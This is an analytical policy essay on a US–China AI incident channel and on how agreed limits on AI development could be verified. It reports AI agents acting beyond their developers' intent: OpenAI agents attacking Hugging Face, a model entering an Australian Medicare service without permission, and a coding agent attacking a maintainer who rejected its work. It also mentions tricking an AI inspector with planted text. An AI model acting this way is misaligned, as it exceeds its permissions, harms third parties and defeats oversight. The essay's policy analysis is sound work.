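| Foreign ministry, China | Diplomats, including a coordinator for AI affairs | Technical expertise |
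| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Researchers with international contacts | Government authority |

CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, has voluntary arrangements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because Burns had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. A Chinese official might hesitate to send CAISI details of a failure, because the Commerce Department also enforces the chip controls against China.

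The June order moved some authority toward the security agencies. Their classified cyber test, which CAISI helps with, determines whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order encourages developers of such models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Officials who had already tested a model would be quicker to recognize strange behavior later. But the process is voluntary and focuses mostly on hacking, while an incident channel depends on reports of what models do after the test, or inside the company before it. The test's secrecy would also limit what Washington could write in a notice, since it could hardly tell Beijing how a model had scored.

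Karson and Koh propose that the State Department lead on the American side, with support from CAISI. A State Department official could direct the office with a deputy from CAISI, much as a diplomat and a military officer share the top posts at the American nuclear center. On the Chinese side, they suggest that the foreign ministry work with the CAC. They also consider letting the CAC lead, so that its technical staff could read a message before passing it up the political hierarchy. That seems better for emergencies, because Chinese diplomats have waited a long time for instructions in past crises. Since the CAC is both a party organ and a state body, Karson and Koh advise that it take part only as a state body.

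CnAISDA looks like CAISI's natural counterpart. *Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) presents it as China's equivalent of the safety institutes that other governments have set up. It cannot speak for the Chinese state or order a company to shut down a model, but its researchers could work with CAISI on definitions and test methods between emergencies, and advise the duty officers during one.

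Senior officials would need experts alongside them. Brookings mentions a July rumor that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's top leaders, to the talks. It advises Washington to respond to any such move by sending officials of comparable political weight, along with qualified experts. An officer on a duty desk would likewise need an engineer to call and a superior who has agreed in advance what the officer may say.

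### How companies would feed reports in

The American–Soviet risk reduction centers worked partly because each government was reporting on its own missiles. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, argues that similar centers for AI would be pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. Some recent hacking by AI models became public only because the companies disclosed it. CNAS (2025) finds that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up.

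The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group, distinguishes two ways companies can tell a government about problems. Information sharing is continuous and often informal, as when a developer briefs officials on a new ability it has found in a model. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has happened. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from CAISI's parent agency, makes the same distinction. An incident channel needs both, because an official who first hears of a model when it escapes will have trouble explaining it to Beijing.

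Some companies are already legally required to report incidents. GCSP lists California's SB 53, which covers "critical safety incidents"; New York's RAISE Act, which gives companies about 72 hours to report; and Chinese frameworks that call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. The two American laws are state laws, so reports under them do not automatically reach the federal officials who would run the channel.

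Suppose that an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese bank. The delays in this table are invented, apart from the 72 hours.

| Route | Hours until the other government has a message |
|---|---|
| The company notices after 6 hours and uses its full 72 to report, a state office takes 4 to forward the report, Washington takes 6 to check it and 1 to send it | 6 + 72 + 4 + 6 + 1 = 89 |
| The company calls CAISI within an hour of noticing, and Washington checks before sending | 6 + 1 + 6 + 1 = 14 |
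| The company calls CAISI, and Washington sends a first message before checking | 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 |
| The bank notices after 3 hours and tells Beijing within an hour, and Beijing asks Washington about it | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 |

Sending the message takes an hour in every row, so a faster link between the capitals would barely help. Nearly all the difference between the rows comes from what happens inside the United States.

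The last route also weakens Al-Sayed's objection. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that victims, as well as developers, can report incidents. Beijing could therefore ask about the break-in even if no American law required the company to disclose it, and Washington would then know which company to call. Reporting rules would still make the answer quicker and more believable, and they matter much more when the victim has not noticed the incident. Karson and Koh accept that both countries' domestic systems are underdeveloped, but want the channel to start anyway because waiting for those systems to mature could take too long. They seem right, provided that nobody treats the channel as a substitute for reporting rules.

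Companies also need a reason to report early. The Future Society (2026), reporting on a 2025 meeting of experts in Athens, lists late detection and the difficulty of rewarding disclosure among the main problems. A company that talks to CAISI voluntarily may stop if it learns that the government shared its account with Beijing. The government could reduce that risk by telling companies in advance which facts it would pass on.

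### What would be serious enough to report?

Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and which endangers life or property enough to require "an urgent large-scale response". This definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. It also sets no threshold for "large-scale", so a duty officer would need more exact criteria.

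In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew on rules for public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety to write a set of tests for whether an AI incident needs an international response, and tried them on ten incidents. An assessor works through eight criteria in order and reaches one of three results: "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if sharing information is enough, and "discard" if no international response is needed.

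| Criterion | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did an AI system help cause the event, and how sure is that? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this kind of event, such as military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the event share a root cause with other recent ones, so that they belong together? |
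| 5. Harm | What kind of harm has occurred, and is it at least level 4 on a five-level scale? |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containing it require other countries? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted event expose a weakness that others share? |

Unlike the others, the third criterion sends an incident straight to "escalate" even if nobody has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues took the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require notice of even a single case of smallpox. A developer may detect the theft of its model but cannot see what the thief does next, and by the time the harm is visible it may be too late to prevent. Many AI laws instead require harm before an incident counts. Gomez and colleagues read SB 53 as counting the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury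 or property damage, though GCSP's summary of the law lists theft without mentioning that condition.

Five of the ten incidents ended in "escalate", including a hacking campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude against critical infrastructure in several countries. Two ended in "alert". In one of those, researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and found about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

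The three "discard" results were an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, military targeting systems, and a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The assessors dropped the ricin case at the first step because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That requirement would be a weakness in a crisis line, because early in an emergency one government may want to ask the other whether an AI system is responsible. A channel should therefore allow questions based on a reasonable suspicion of AI involvement, even if a formal notice requires more.

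The criteria worked least well for harms that build up over time. Users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualized images an hour of people who had not consented, and the assessors could escalate the case only by grouping the images together. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Neither the grouped images nor psychological harm from chatbots reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions, so the assessors escalated both based on their judgment of the total harm. A continuous harm would trigger escalation either constantly or never, so Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in its rate, as banks do with fraud losses.

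They also varied facts about each incident, such as how many countries it affected or whether the developer's data was available, to see when the result would change. But ten incidents is a small sample, two of them share an entry in the public database of AI incidents, and other assessors might have judged the incidents differently. The failures are more convincing than the successes, because one case can show that a rule misses something.

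The slow harms matter less for a channel between Washington and Beijing than for a regulator, because neither government would need to send an urgent message about them. Intent is a bigger problem. Gomez and colleagues left it out of their criteria because assessors can rarely establish it at the start, but Karson and Koh's exclusion of state attacks depends on knowing it. The Claude hacking campaign met the test for "escalate", yet Washington would complain to Beijing about hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state, probably through another channel, rather than send a helpful notice.

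How often the two governments use the channel would also depend on its numerical thresholds. SB 53 uses thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. European rules for computer failures at financial companies include much lower ones, such as 100,000 affected clients or losses above €100,000. Under the American figures, Washington and Beijing would talk only after a disaster, while the European ones might produce too many reports of ordinary failures. A workable compromise would reserve urgent notices for the third criterion and for severe harm that crosses a border, and send "alert" cases like the Moltbook exposure as routine messages. Karson and Koh also propose three tiers of use, drawing on the Frontier Model Forum's distinctions among information sharing, reporting and response.

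### What the message would contain

After the September agreement, the IAPS memo *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification* recommended that the two sides use a standard text template. Text gives the receiving side time to translate and check a message, as it did on the Moscow hotline. A template also means that a tired officer doesn't have to decide what to mention. An undated proposal, *Incident reporting*, would allow 48 hours to submit a report. The report would include the nature of the failure, whether the developer has contained it, its effects, the planned next steps and a model card, which is a document describing the model.

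Forty-eight hours is reasonable for a full account of an incident but far too long for a first warning. American and Chinese experts quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describe a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and one government has minutes to decide whether the other attacked. The stakes could be very high because the 2022 American nuclear policy, in Al-Sayed's reading, suggests that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks.

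A government could tell its rival about an incident in two messages. It would send the first within an hour or so of a credible report. This message might contain only the time, the affected systems, a contact and the sentence "we are investigating and did not order this". It would send the second when engineers knew more. Officials would need to be able to correct the first message without embarrassment, or cautious ones would hold it back until they were certain. No arrangement of this kind could reliably meet a deadline of minutes. The better protection in such cases is to keep AI agents away from command networks and to give leaders more time before they must respond.

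The most useful facts would be those the other side could check. If Washington listed the internet addresses that the runaway agents were using, Chinese engineers could compare the list with the bank's records. They could also block those addresses, even if they doubted Washington's explanation.

Karson and Koh's channel would only carry information, so neither government would have to help the other. In practice, a victim would soon ask for the company to shut down its agents, keep its logs or explain how the agents got in. The template could have a place for such requests and for a yes or no answer. China already has an administrative structure that could handle a notice. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes China's emergency law, which divides the work into preparation, early warning, response and recovery, and a Chinese standards body has adopted the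 same four phases for AI emergencies.

Routine messages would keep the line in use between emergencies. The two sides could begin the habit of talking that Kelly and colleagues recommend with a monthly exchange about incidents already in the news, which is close to Chan's idea. Each side would classify the same few incidents under the agreed threshold and compare the results. If Washington marked the Moltbook exposure as minor and Beijing marked it as urgent, they would discover the disagreement before it could do harm. Twice a year they might also run a drill on an invented case, including calls to real companies, so that officers learn who answers at night. Officers could not learn this from the poems that Washington and Moscow exchanged as tests.

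### Three real cases

Three events in 2026 show how these rules would apply. None was mainly a dispute between the United States and China.

| Event | Who would notify whom | Does Karson and Koh's definition cover it? | Likely result under the eight criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face to CAISI, then Washington to Beijing if Chinese users were at risk | Probably, if the threat to property was large enough | Escalate |
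| An OpenAI model enters an Australian Medicare statistics service | OpenAI to the US and Australian governments | Probably not | Alert, or escalate if OpenAI had lost control |
| AI-discovered weaknesses in cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI to Washington, then Washington to whichever governments it chose | No | Alert at most |

According to IAPS, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out an attack from start to finish against its developer's intentions. The attack was a discrete event and the behavior was unexpected, but it is unclear whether it endangered property enough to need a large-scale response, as the definition requires. The eight criteria are easier to apply, because a developer's loss of control is enough by itself to trigger escalation.

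The attack could have affected China, although Washington might reasonably have treated it as a domestic matter because both companies involved were American. Developers around the world download models from Hugging Face, and if the agents had altered any of those models, Chinese companies could have been running the altered versions within hours. Washington could have told Beijing when the attack began, whether it was over and which files to check. It would have withheld how the agents got in, at least until Hugging Face had fixed the weakness, along with details of what the agents could do. Beijing would also have learned from a short notice how Washington behaves when an American company is at fault, which would be useful to know before a more serious case.

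The second event involved a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. A model entering such a service without permission is unexpected behavior, but unless it damaged records or exposed patients, it hardly endangered life or property on a large scale. The Australian government was the obvious recipient of a notice, but it would not be part of a channel between Washington and Beijing. OpenAI could have given Australia the model's full activity log, since Australian officials needed to know what the model had accessed or changed and the United States is their ally. China could have received a short summary later in the routine exchange.

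Suppose the model had entered a Chinese health database instead. The harm would be the same size, so the definition would still probably not cover the incident, but Beijing would certainly want to know. Karson and Koh list unintended effects across borders among the risks the channel should address, so the threshold should account for them. One simple rule would be to notify the other government whenever an AI system enters its public networks without permission, however small the damage.

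The third event shows what an incident channel cannot easily handle. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026), the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

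The models had discovered something dangerous, but nothing had malfunctioned and nobody had misused a model, so this was not an incident in Karson and Koh's sense. Reporting it would be closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls information sharing. The discovery could matter to more people than either break-in, including people in China. It could also help the NSA, which protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that the United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. There appears to be no public report that it briefed China.

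Washington could still have sent Beijing a useful warning. The companies said publicly that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and that they would finish their own move to those standards in the first half of 2027. Defenders can act on that information without attackers learning where to look, whereas naming the weak algorithms would help both. Because the companies published this themselves, a private message would have added little except perhaps a promise not to exploit the weaknesses, which Beijing could not have verified.

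### Weakness, deception and silence

Critics of such a channel can object that every alert reveals a weakness to a rival. How much it reveals depends on what the rival already knows. If AI agents have broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing can already see the damage, and a notice mainly explains it. If a thief has stolen a model's weights from an American laboratory, Beijing may know nothing, and a notice would reveal that the model exists, that the laboratory's security failed and that a stolen copy is out there. Chinese intelligence might then look for the copy. Washington would have to weigh that risk against the chance that terrorists would use the model first. It would probably wait for evidence that the thieves had used the model, which a voluntary channel would allow. The objection is therefore strongest for the early warnings that Gomez and colleagues consider most valuable.

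Limiting the harm from a deceptive notice is easier than preventing the deception. A government can protect itself against an attacker posing as innocent by checking every notice and continuing to defend its networks while it does so. Blocking a list of hostile addresses is sensible whether the agents escaped or their government sent them. An attacker that supplied a true list would weaken its own attack, and the victim would soon discover a false one. The sender's explanation of its intent is as hard to verify as on any hotline, so the recipient should give it much less weight than the technical facts.

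The worry that Beijing will ignore alerts has the best support in the historical record. War on the Rocks reports that Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times, while China has repeatedly refused American calls or left them unanswered. A text channel avoids part of this problem. Anyone who answers a telephone has to say something, and Chinese officials often aren't allowed to speak until their leaders have decided on a position. With a written notice, the recipient can acknowledge it automatically, pass it to an engineer and reply later. A notice that lists addresses to block can help even if nobody replies.

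China could still suspend the channel to show displeasure, as it did when it canceled military talks in 2022. Civilian hosts and a narrow subject make that less likely but don't rule it out. The two governments could agree to keep sending notices when meetings stop. Russia kept sending missile launch notices after it suspended New START, so a government can do this if it chooses. Beijing would have its own reason to keep reading the notices, since the next runaway agents might reach a Chinese network.

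## What agreed limits on AI development would require

A government can tell its rival about a runaway AI agent without restricting its own AI development. An agreed limit would require it to restrict that development without being sure that its rival was complying. Washington and Beijing could therefore run an incident channel for years and still be far from agreeing on limits.

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted mechanisms for later use and did not ask anyone to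 slow down yet.

Advocates of a slowdown wanted an international effort because slowing down alone puts a developer at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly see a need to slow down but that no company can risk doing it alone. Countries have the same problem. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai infers from one pause proposal that both the United States and China would have to take part.

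An agreement would have to define what it limits and let each side verify that the other is complying. It would also have to attach serious consequences to cheating and give the side that is behind a reason to sign.

### What would the agreement limit?

The simplest thing to limit is the amount of computing used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research, while letting people keep the AI applications they already have. Outsiders can estimate the scale of training from the number of chips and how long they run. Research is much harder to observe, but an agreement that ignored it would soon weaken as better methods reduced the computing needed to train a model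 of a given ability. IFP thinks the efficiency of training may be rising at least tenfold a year.

IFP itself would rather set thresholds in advance. If AI research done by AI systems crossed one, companies would move computing power and staff to safety work or new applications. One of its examples is a model that finds an efficient way to break a major encryption system such as RSA or AES. Two rivals would find such a rule hard to apply. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses on December 5, they did not name the algorithms, so Beijing could not tell from the announcement whether the companies had crossed IFP's threshold.

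In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for limiting the speed of AI progress because AI now does much of the work of building its successors and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

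In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines American legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. A speed limit would leave companies freer than a ceiling on training, but a foreign government would find it harder to check, because somebody inside the company would have to judge how much of the research AI was doing. The Chinese government might not accept the judgment of evaluators whom Anthropic trusts.

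### When secret cheating pays

The numbers in this example are invented. Two governments have agreed on a limit, and one of them considers breaking it in secret. Count the value of keeping the deal as zero. If nobody detects the secret project in time, the cheater gains G. If the other side catches it, the cheater ends up worse off by L than if it had kept the deal. With a chance of detection p:

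Expected value of cheating = (1 − p) × G − p × L

Restraint pays when this is below zero, which means p > G / (G + L)

With G = 3 and L = 2, the chance of detection has to exceed 3/5, or 60%. The table varies the two numbers.

| Invented case | G | L | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 2 | More than 60% |
| Larger prize | 8 | 2 | More than 80% |
| Prize is a lead that may last for good | 48 | 2 | More than 96% |
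| Cheater loses little if the deal collapses | 3 | 0.5 | More than 86% |
| Heavy penalty | 3 | 12 | More than 20% |

The third case is awkward for supporters of a slowdown. The belief that AI will soon improve itself rapidly is their best argument for a limit, but it also makes cheating more tempting, because whoever builds such a system first might never lose the lead.

The same belief can also encourage restraint if governments fear the technology. Suppose a secret project carries a risk of disaster at home, which the cheating government counts as a loss of 5 whether or not it is caught. In the case with the larger prize, the chance of detection then needs to exceed only (8 − 5) / (8 + 2), or 30%, instead of 80%. If the government feared a loss greater than G, it would hold back even without inspections.

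L depends partly on what happens after a violation. The 2015 cyber agreement set no penalty, and its effect faded once the threat of sanctions lost its force. Under an AI agreement, the injured side could at least resume its own development. That threat is credible because the injured side would want to resume anyway, but resuming may come too late if the cheater is already far ahead.

Detection has to be quick as well as likely. If inspectors have a 25% chance of finding a secret project in each quarter, they have a 68% chance of finding it within a year but only 44% within six months. In the starting case, that is enough to deter a year-long project but not a six-month one.

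### Ways to check

Most plans for verifying limits on AI development start with AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking them because secret data centers seem hard to detect. Few companies make advanced chips, so auditors could compare those companies' production and sales records with the computing power each side declares. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several other checks, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) lists newer techniques for checking how chips are being used without revealing a company's secrets.

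| Method | What it could reveal | How a cheater might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | How many chips exist and who has them | Smuggle chips or buy through front companies |
| Inspections and cameras at data centers | Hidden rooms, missing chips, tampering | Spread the work over many small sites |
| Power meters | Whether chips are training a model or running a finished one | Make training draw power like ordinary use |
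| Repeating a sample of computing jobs | Whether a declared job is the one that ran | Use chips that nobody declared |
| A trusted AI inspector that reads secret files and reports only whether there was a breach | What a company is actually working on | Plant text that tricks the inspector |
| Whistleblowers | Projects that employees know about | Choose loyal staff and threaten the rest |
| Intelligence, including satellites and intercepted messages | Undeclared data centers | Conceal the site and its power supply |

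Verifying limits through records, human inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence requires no new inventions. According to IFP, power meters, repeated computing jobs and AI inspectors are not mature methods. IFP optimistically estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) likewise describes a small group of engineers.

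A treaty signed today would therefore be blunt. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says that a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centers down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Better verification tools would let the data centers reopen for permitted work. IFP similarly warns that, without such tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

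Several weak methods together can be as effective as one strong one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of five methods has a 20% chance of detecting a violation. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, which is above the 60% in the starting case. But they may not fail independently, because a government that hides a data center, stocks it with smuggled chips and staffs it with loyal engineers has defeated most of the methods at once.

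More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the five methods wrongly flags an honest country in 5% of years, the country will face at least one false accusation in about 23% of years. The two sides would need a way to ask each other about a suspicious reading before they punished anyone. An incident channel already in use could help, since its officers would be used to asking each other technical questions.

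*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that limits need not wait for new technology. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, question employees and examine the hardware. Companies already log most of this for their own purposes, so hiding a large training run from inspectors would be very difficult. Inspectors could also check more detailed rules, such as how long AI agents may work without supervision or which skills a company may train into its models.

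Choussat and Khoja are probably right that their plan would work against violations inside the inspected companies. The objection is that it would expose trade secrets, to which they answer that states can already steal those secrets by bribing employees or hacking. They also compare their plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads. But inspectors who read a company's code and experiment logs would learn how to build its models, whereas inspectors can count warheads without learning how to build one. The seismic stations of 1986 likewise recorded explosions without revealing weapon designs. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from even using two of Anthropic's models, so letting Chinese officials read the company's code would require an enormous change of policy.

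Chip records are also incomplete. Choussat and Khoja think that auditing the main suppliers would reliably show how many chips exist. However, IFP reports that chips have been smuggled into China and that foundries may have made others for Chinese front companies, so the first inventory would miss some chips. Chinese developers have also trained models on chips rented in other countries, which the White House says include Thailand. American developers use foreign data centers too, so an agreement between two governments would need the cooperation of many host countries.

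*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that checks that can withstand a highly capable AI adversary may be very difficult to build, and that engineers must start on some of them early. IFP proposes a contest to find weaknesses in the checks in advance. Teams would receive small clusters of chips, sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. The results would give negotiators a rough idea of p, though IFP concedes that no contest could match the efforts of a determined intelligence service.

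### How far behind is China?

Estimates of how far China lags in AI depend on the measure used. The table combines figures from IFP, the UN's scientific panel and Bloomberg Intelligence, whose estimates China Daily reported in October 2026.

| Measure | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time by which Chinese models trail the frontier | About 8 months | IFP |
| Benchmark scores of the top models | China about 3% behind, down from 15% earlier in 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence |
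| Share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers | US about 75%, China about 15% | UN panel |
| Computing power available for AI | US about 10 times China's | IFP |
| Production of AI computing power | US 50 to 100 times China's | IFP |

The first two estimates can both be right, because leading models' scores bunch together when they get most of a test's questions right, even if one model is months ahead on harder work. The American lead in available computing is much smaller than the lead in production because China buys some American chips legally, smuggles others and rents more abroad. A November rule now restricts renting.

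An eight-month lead limits what the United States could do alone. If American companies stopped improving their models and China kept its pace, China would catch up in eight months. If they slowed to half speed, China would catch up in sixteen months, and American models would have been delayed by only eight. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. A delay that long would require either a larger lead or China's participation. This arithmetic is too pessimistic if Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, because slower American progress would then slow them too. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping such copying would add about seven months to the lead.

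### A bargain for the side behind

Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. That objection is more serious for some forms of limit than for others. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China.

| Invented rule | US may use | China may use | American advantage |
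|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| Each side cuts by half | 50 | 5 | 10 to 1 |
| Separate ceilings | 60 | 20 | 3 to 1 |
| The same ceiling for both | 20 | 20 | None, once China has the chips |

A freeze would keep China in second place, even though it looks even-handed. An equal ceiling would let China catch up, but the United States would have to give up four-fifths of its computing power. Separate ceilings are a compromise, but a weaker power may not accept them for long. In 1922 Japan agreed by treaty to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage that Britain and the United States were each allowed, and in 1934 it announced that it would withdraw.

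Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual agreement. Such a threat raises L in the toy calculation, and so does a better offer, because it gives China more to lose if the deal collapses. A deal reached through a better offer seems more likely to last, because Beijing can answer trade pressure with its own, as it did with rare earths in 2025, and a government that signed only under threat would look for a way out.

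Several American supporters of pacing want to widen the gap with China. Amodei would seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up. IFP thinks tighter controls on chips and copying could, at best, extend the lead to more than two years, which would give the United States time for safety work and leverage in talks. These measures are reasonable insurance in case there is no agreement, but each one also makes a freeze less attractive to Beijing. American negotiators would eventually have to say whether they might relax any controls in return for limits they could verify. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as divided between using the controls in deals with China and enforcing them strictly.

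### The argument in Washington

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, said of the warnings, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks does not object to companies slowing down on their own but says they should ask for nothing in return. He wants to hold developers accountable through product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, rather than through a system of government approval.

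Liability requires no treaty or inspectors. But courts usually act after the harm, and an American judgment would do little to restrain a laboratory in Shanghai. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes his argument that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

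Trump is reluctant to add guardrails because the United States could lose its lead, a worry Leavy (2026) shares in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The objection is strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone, for the reasons in the arithmetic above. It is weaker against a mutual limit, where the question is whether each side could detect cheating in time. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

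Public opinion may push governments toward limits. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Choussat and Khoja expect a severe shock, such as mass unemployment or a terrorist attack, to create political will in both countries at once. It might, but it could equally lead each government to blame the other.

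### Can talks prepare limits?

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said in October that arms control was not the right framework for AI at this stage, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition. China Daily reports that he suggested exchanges on how to test for loss of control, how to examine models that behave differently when they notice a test, and how to build closed environments that really contain a model.

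Lewis's objections are good reasons not to open treaty negotiations now, but they also show what talks could do first. If American and Chinese engineers found the same failures in their models, their governments might come to fear their own secret projects as well as a rival's success. In the calculation, that fear lowers the detection rate a deal needs from 80% to 30%. Sheehan's exchanges could supply some of this evidence without binding anyone, and could also settle the definitions any later limit would need.

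IFP wants the official dialogue to also cover which verification tools each side would accept and whether the two governments or a third party would do the checking. Some of this work has begun unofficially. On November 24, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a joint paper on the possibilities and limits of cooperation on verification. Like the Soviet scientists who discussed missile defense in the 1960s, these researchers cannot make commitments for their governments.

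Talks could replace formal limits where a careless state would mainly harm itself. A government that understands why AI agents should not control its nuclear command network has its own reason to keep them out, so shared standards may be enough. Shared standards are unlikely to be enough to restrain a race to automate AI research, because each side fears what it would lose if it alone held back.

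Talks may also delay limits. A government can spend years discussing definitions while its companies keep building, and it can say verification isn't ready for as long as it likes, as happened with nuclear testing. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) warns that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. An eight-month gap could close before a working group finished its first report.

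So far, though, there has been no negotiation on limits for the dialogue to displace. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported before the September summit that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, yet neither government's account of the results includes a limit on development. If the two sides want to prepare for such a limit, a joint trial of a power meter at one small data center in each country would be a useful early test. The trial would cost little and reveal few secrets, and a refusal by either side would be informative.
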